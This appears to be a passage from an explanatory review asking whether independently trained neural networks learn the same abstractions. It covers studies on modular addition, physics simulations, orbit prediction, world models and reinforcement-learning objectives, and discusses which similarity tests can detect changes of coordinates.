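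Modular arithmetic once seemed to provide a clearer counterexample. It works like a clock face, on which 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks trained on such sums can learn different algorithms, depending on their width and how strongly they use attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn, the position of 2. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 60°. However, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, the pizza algorithm's score for each answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

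$$\text{score}(c)=\left|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, and k sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The numbers 2 and 8 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings. The clock algorithm's score does not depend on how far apart the inputs are.

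McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two algorithms are less different than they seemed. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to candidates that lie close together on its circle, and combining several circles leaves only one number.

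Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, a clock and a pizza. In both, the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed the disc expected of the pizza algorithm, with over 99% of the variation in two directions. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two designs were also nearly indistinguishable. A fourth design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of combining them first, formed a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened version of that torus, so the researchers regard all the networks as using the same family of shapes, although a network's design determined which shape it learned.

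Some dispute remains. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained with several learning rules all scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a measure from Zhong and colleagues. All of these networks are clocks by that measure, on which the original clock network scored 0.85 and the pizza network 0.17.

The same input can have different nearest neighbours in two networks, even if they use the same algorithm. Suppose one network places the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle in the usual order, and another places each number five positions after the previous one. The nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11 in the first network, but 5 and 7 in the second. The same happens for every number, so the overlap is zero when measured with two neighbours. Multiplying every number by 5 leaves the rules of addition on a 12-hour clock unchanged, so both arrangements work equally well and the data don't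 favour either. Real networks often use several circles, which reduces the effect, but McCracken and colleagues describe the choice of circles as random.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that a network with 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23, used all 11 possible circles, each with a different spacing between numbers. If a network gave these circles equal weight, all numbers would be equally far apart and nearest neighbours would be meaningless. Low neighbour overlap in modular arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that networks have learned different things.

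### People wrote the rules

A sceptic can object that these experiments build in the shared structure they set out to find. Doshi and colleagues gave two languages the same upper grammar, and the networks found it. The networks' agreement shows that learners can find a common cause when one exists, but not that such causes exist in nature. Researchers also choose processes with compact descriptions, because they can calculate the ideal answer for those. Random Othello games have the same limitation, since people invented the game.

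The objection is right about nature, but the results were not inevitable. Doshi and colleagues' weak networks were trained on data with the same common cause and did not find it, and Park's single-task networks represented one set of cities in different ways. Researchers wrote only the rules, not the representations. They did not put a fractal into the Mess3 sequences or label which hidden state had produced each symbol.

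Artificial data can also make results from natural data easier to interpret. Researchers can change the number of shared levels in a grammar and measure how likely agreement is with and without a common cause. These estimates would apply to molecules or galaxies only if the networks and the structure of the data were similar enough.

Some evidence suggests that the same mechanisms operate outside artificial data. Doshi and colleagues' theory predicts that a model's representations of a sentence and its translation should become more similar if the part of each layer that is linearly predictable from the previous layer is subtracted, because this leaves the newly computed, more abstract information. The subtraction increased similarity across most layers of two language models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on English sentences paired with Romanian or Polish translations. However, people wrote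 those sentences and their translations, so the hierarchy could have come from a shared human source.

The evidence for belief geometry in natural text is weaker. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that ordinary language models represent the right beliefs when their prompt contains a sequence from a hidden Markov process, but that sequence is artificial. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on natural text, and found 13 candidates. The two main tests, one based on prediction and the other on altering the model's activity, agreed for only one of them. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

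## Physics simulations and simulated environments

Like an artificial grammar, a simulated pendulum has known hidden causes, but several different sets of state variables describe its motion equally well. State variables are quantities that together determine what a system will do next. If the abstractions that networks learn from motion are driven by the world, separately trained networks should find the same state variables or sets that can be converted into one another.

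### Compressing observations into a few variables

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciNet, a neural network with two parts. The first part compresses observations of a physical system, such as a series of positions, into the activity of a few neurons. The second part receives only that activity and a question, such as where the object will be later, and outputs an answer. For a damped pendulum, SciNet used one neuron for the frequency and another for the damping, and left the spare neurons at zero.

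In another test, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. The researchers allowed its stored variables to change only by a fixed amount each week. SciNet then stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although its data contained no such angles.

The restriction explains this result. The simulation assumed circular orbits, so Earth moves about 6.9° a week around the Sun and Mars about 3.7°. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards when seen from Earth, so its angle as seen from Earth can't change by a fixed amount each week. But the sum of the two Sun-centred angles grows by a steady 10.6° a week and their difference by a steady 3.2°, so mixtures of the two angles satisfy the restriction as well as the separate angles do. Iten and colleagues stress that researchers choose what counts as a good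 set of variables, and that it is not a property of the system. Here, which variables could satisfy the restriction people chose depended on how the planets move.

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to compress video frames into an embedding and predict the next frames from it. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, but a single pendulum has only two state variables. To find the number of variables, they estimated how many dimensions the embeddings filled. If points fill d dimensions, the number within a short distance r of any point grows as r^d, so doubling r multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four. A second network then compressed the embeddings into the estimated number of variables.

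A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, has four state variables. The program estimated 4.7 (Columbia Engineering, 2022). Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so they got the right answer partly from knowledge of physics. For systems with no known answer, the program estimated 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire.

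According to Columbia Engineering, the program found the same number of variables each time the researchers restarted it, but the variables were different. The university's account doesn't say how different they were or whether one run's variables could be calculated from another's. The paper states more generally that a system's state variables are not unique.

Two of the double pendulum's four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms, while the other two matched no familiar quantity. Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate familiar quantities from all four variables. Its errors were about 10° for the angles. For the angular velocities, its errors were roughly half those of the best alternative, which used the four main directions of a larger embedding. The other two variables therefore probably held information about velocity in an unfamiliar form.

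### One pendulum, several descriptions

A pendulum making small swings shows how the same information can take different forms. In the table, the angle and the velocity are each scaled to a maximum of 1, and movement to the right is positive.

| Moment | Angle, velocity | Their sum, their difference | Amplitude, phase | Kinetic energy, potential energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end, at rest | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0° | 0, 0.5 |
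| Bottom, moving left | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 90° | 0.5, 0 |
| Left end, at rest | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 1, 180° | 0, 0.5 |
| Bottom, moving right | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 270° | 0.5, 0 |

The first three descriptions give each moment its own pair of numbers, so any of them is enough to predict the motion. A linear probe can recover the angle from the sum and the difference by adding them and halving the result. It can't recover the angle from the amplitude and phase, because the angle is the amplitude times the cosine of the phase, but a nonlinear predictor could.

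Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as another possible set of variables, but the energies are the same at both ends of the swing. If a network stored only the energies, no predictor could recover the difference between left and right. Two networks therefore capture the same information about a system's state only if each one's variables can be calculated from the other's.

### Two forms of mechanics

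*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn the same theory of motion. For each physical system, a small network learns a function S of position x and velocity y. A final layer shared by all the systems then predicts the acceleration by combining 172 candidate expressions built from x, y and the derivatives of S.

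Textbook mechanics offers two functions that could serve as S. The Hamiltonian is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, and the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For a weight on a spring, with mass and stiffness set to 1, both give the correct acceleration of −x:

$$S=\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac12x^2:\quad -\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}=-x$$

$$S=\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac12x^2:\quad \frac{\partial S/\partial x}{\partial^2S/\partial y^2}=-x$$

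Observations of the spring therefore can't determine which function a network should learn.

Fu and colleagues first trained 50 networks on each of four systems separately. They reduced each network's final-layer activity to its main direction of variation and found strong correlations between most pairs of networks. They concluded that two AI scientists do agree, but noted that, for these simple systems, the main direction corresponds mostly to the true acceleration, which the networks learned to output. Accurate networks would therefore agree on it whatever theory they had learned.

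The functions themselves are better evidence. In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on up to six systems, adding one at a time. They approximated each network's S as a weighted sum of kinetic and potential energy, and classified the network as Hamiltonian if the two weights had the same sign and Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. With only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian, compared with the 50% expected from random signs. After the researchers added gravitational attraction and springs that obey relativity, the networks shifted to the Lagrangian. In a separate test on a double pendulum, the expressions in the final layer could reproduce the Lagrangian calculation with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian one.

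The form of the data explains much of this shift, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Hamilton's equations describe changes in momentum, but the networks received velocities. Momentum is not proportional to velocity for a relativistic spring, so the Hamiltonian calculation gives the wrong acceleration while the Lagrangian one still works. People therefore chose coordinates that favoured the Lagrangian theory. This may not fully explain the shift, which began with gravitational attraction, where velocity can still be used as momentum. The networks also shared a design built around a single function S, so the experiment mainly shows how repeatable the result is within that design.

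### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. On new solar systems, it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law says that

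$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where the m's are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Across five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three ignored distance altogether. A predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

A change of coordinates can't explain the failure, because Vafa and colleagues' main test works however the network stores the state internally. They trained the network further on 100 small artificial datasets, in which the right output depended only on the true state of the solar system, and then checked whether it made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The network often gave different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones.

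The force may be an unfair test of the network, however. A planet's mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit, because a heavier planet is also harder to accelerate. The network was trained only to predict orbits, so representing planetary masses would have helped it little. This could explain why the formulas got the masses wrong, but not why most of them left out distance.

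A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), found that what a transformer learns from these orbits depends on how many past positions it can use. With a long history, it learned something like Kepler's description, in which each planet follows an ellipse. With a short history, it learned something like Newton's, based on forces. The difference makes sense, because many past positions are enough to fit an ellipse, while a network that has only the last two needs the acceleration a to find the next one:

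$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

Here Δt is the time between observations, and the acceleration depends on the planet's distance from the Sun. The choice of history length therefore determined which correct description the network learned. For a single planet around a known Sun, each description can be converted into the other, since the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and where it is on that ellipse. But Newton's law also applies to systems in which nothing follows an ellipse, so a network that had learned only ellipses would fail on those systems.

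### Forecasting fluids and other moving systems

In *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026) directly compared 11 kinds of network that they trained on seven simulated systems, including a double pendulum, a chaotic system called Lorenz-63 and a simplified model of the wake behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid. Each network compresses a stretch of past motion into an embedding and uses it to predict what comes next. To compare the embeddings, the researchers described each one by its similarity to a fixed set of anchors, as Li and Walsh did for atoms.

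Networks mostly resembled others of the same family, such as recurrent or simple feed-forward networks. Similarity generally rose with accuracy, but transformers and echo-state networks forecast well without closely resembling other networks. Echo-state networks are recurrent networks whose internal connections normally stay random while training adjusts only the output layer.

This pattern fits the view that shared design drives convergence. But the low scores don't show that the transformers found different state variables, because anchors don't correct for uneven stretching or bending. A network that stored a pendulum's amplitude and phase would score low against one that stored its angle and velocity, even though either pair fully describes the pendulum's state.

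A similar problem arises within individual weather models. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes how two forecasting models, Aurora and ArchesWeather, store features in a form that drifts from layer to layer. The researchers trained translators to convert each model's earlier layers into the form of its last one, but did not compare the two models with each other. If layers of the same network need translation, a low similarity score computed between two weather models without it would be weak evidence that they represent the atmosphere differently.

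### Models of simulated environments

In this field, a world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models on five simulated tasks: moving through a maze, moving past a wall, pushing a block, handling a rope and gathering loose particles. Each model combined an image network that stayed fixed during training with a six-layer predictor that learned how the scene would change. The predictor's design was the same in every model, but the image network differed between models and was one of four sizes of DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE or ResNet.

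They chose the model with the smallest DINOv2 as a reference because it planned well across the tasks, and measured its neighbour overlap with the others during ten rounds of training. The overlap rose on most tasks for the SigLIP and MAE models but stayed low for the ResNet model. After one round, the overlap between predictors was usually lower than that between their image networks, and it often rose again by the tenth round, which suggests that the agreement was not simply carried over from the image networks. But in longer runs of up to 50 rounds, the overlap between predictors did not keep rising steadily.

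Li and colleagues attribute ResNet's low overlap to its design, since it was the only image network that was not a transformer. But the ResNet model also planned badly, succeeding in 26% of block-pushing trials compared with 90% for the reference. Its low overlap could therefore be due to its design or its poor performance, since the world-driven view also predicts that a weak model will differ from strong ones.

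Li and colleagues tested whether the models could use each other's representations by joining the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They froze both halves and trained small networks to convert between the halves' representations. The table shows how often each combination reached its goal.

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (original model) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
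| SigLIP | SigLIP (original model) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MAE | MAE (original model) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

In the maze, every combination worked fairly well, so the halves hold much of the same information about movement, but in different coordinates. The wall task was harder, and combinations that began with MAE almost always failed. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to MAE's weaker planning, but the original MAE model still succeeded 56% of the time. Its first three layers may have stored the necessary information in a form that the small converters couldn't translate. Repeating the test with an untrained second half would show how much of the success came from the converters.

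These models also depend partly on people, even though their tasks are simulated, because the image networks learned from large collections of pictures and, in SigLIP's case, captions. The experiment shows that different visual inputs can lead to similar predictors. It did not test whether different kinds of predictor would converge, because the predictors shared a design and learned from the same environments.

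*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compares two world models with different designs. IRIS encodes each video game frame as 16 symbols and uses a transformer to predict the next symbols, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion. Zhang fitted linear probes to both models on Breakout and Pong.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
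| Breakout: ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Breakout: paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong: ball position | – | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The numbers are R² at the best layer. The ball's position is the informative case because a linear probe can find it in both models but not in the pixels. The paddle's position is so easy to read from the pixels that agreement on it is little evidence of convergence. In Breakout, the ball's position was about equally readable in every layer of IRIS's transformer, but in DIAMOND it was readable mainly around the narrowest part of the network. Comparing the two models at a single fixed depth could therefore miss what they share.

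The probes don't show that predicting motion led IRIS to represent the ball's position. The part that turns images into symbols already gave an R² of 0.83 for horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02. Zhang also shifted IRIS's activity along the direction the probe found, and larger shifts changed the predictions more. This suggests that the model uses the ball's position, but the test needs a comparison with shifts in random directions, because large ones might also change the predictions.

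### The learning objective changes which states look alike

Networks that act in an environment don't need to represent everything about it. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards which actions to take. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to find a goal in a maze. The networks had the same layers except at the output. One was trained with DQN, which learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The other was trained with PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of each action.

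In a grid of four squares with the goal at the top right, for example, the top-left and bottom-right squares are mirror images. Both are one step from the goal, so a network that estimates future reward can treat them alike. A network that chooses actions has to tell them apart, because the best move is right from the top-left square and up from the bottom-right one.

In the larger maze, DQN likewise gave similar representations to places that were equivalent under the maze's symmetry, and PPO to places with the same best action. Both networks solved the maze. DQN also differs from PPO in learning from stored past experience rather than only fresh experience, so Halvagal and colleagues ran a third method, SARSA, which estimates rewards like DQN but learns from fresh experience like PPO. SARSA's representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective caused the difference. The same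 pattern appeared more weakly in Pong and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

As with Park's cities, networks that performed well in the same world did not all arrange its states in the same way. This is weaker evidence against world-driven abstractions, because the distance to the goal and the best direction to move are both facts about the maze. The choice of objective determined which of them dominated the representation. Halvagal and colleagues measured only which places each network represented similarly, so each may also have held some of the information that dominated the other's representation. However, PPO's estimates of future reward were less accurate than DQN's, so its information about distance was probably poorer.

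### Which tests can detect a change of coordinates

The next table shows the results the main tests would usually give if two networks represented the same system differently. In the last column, one network has lost a variable that the other keeps, as with the pendulum's energies.

| Test | Rotated | Unevenly stretched | Bent but reversible | One variable lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply one network's predictor to the other unchanged | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
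| Compare similarities between inputs (CKA, anchors) | High score | Lower score | Lower score | Lower score |
| Fit a linear map each way | Works | Works | Often fails | Fails one way |
| Fit a flexible predictor each way | Works | Works | Works | Fails one way |
| Count the variables | Same | Same | Same | Usually different |

Duraphe and colleagues reserve the term "scientific alignment" for success on the first test, which is too strict a standard for shared abstractions because even a rotation fails it. Counting variables is too lenient on its own, because it can't distinguish a single pendulum from a planet moving around a known circle at a varying speed, since both need two numbers.

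Using a flexible predictor to calculate each network's representation from the other's best matches the idea of agreement up to a change of coordinates, but networks can pass this test too easily. Two networks that each stored a complete copy of the video would pass, because each copy can be calculated from the other, even though neither network had summarised anything. Researchers therefore also need evidence that the networks discard most of their input.

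Both SciNet and the program by Chen and colleagues meet that condition by design, because they force the information through a few variables. If two runs of the program each find four variables that fully describe a double pendulum, each set must be a function of the other. Fitting predictors from one run's variables to the other's, and testing them on new videos, would show whether the differences Columbia Engineering describes are only differences of coordinates. The same test could show whether Kucukahmetler and colleagues' transformers hold different information from the other networks or only arrange it differently. These networks' embeddings are less compressed, so the predictors would have to do clearly better than ones fitted on untrained networks.

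Even a successful conversion leaves the common-source confound, since most of the networks compared here shared a simulator and many shared a design. To reduce this overlap, researchers could train two networks with different designs and objectives on separate sets of computer-generated video game levels, then fit the conversion on levels that neither network had trained on. The governing variables would be the positions and speeds of objects, and the decoys could include background colour. If the governing variables converted well in both directions and the decoys did not, the rules of motion would explain the result better than shared images or a shared tendency to copy the screen.
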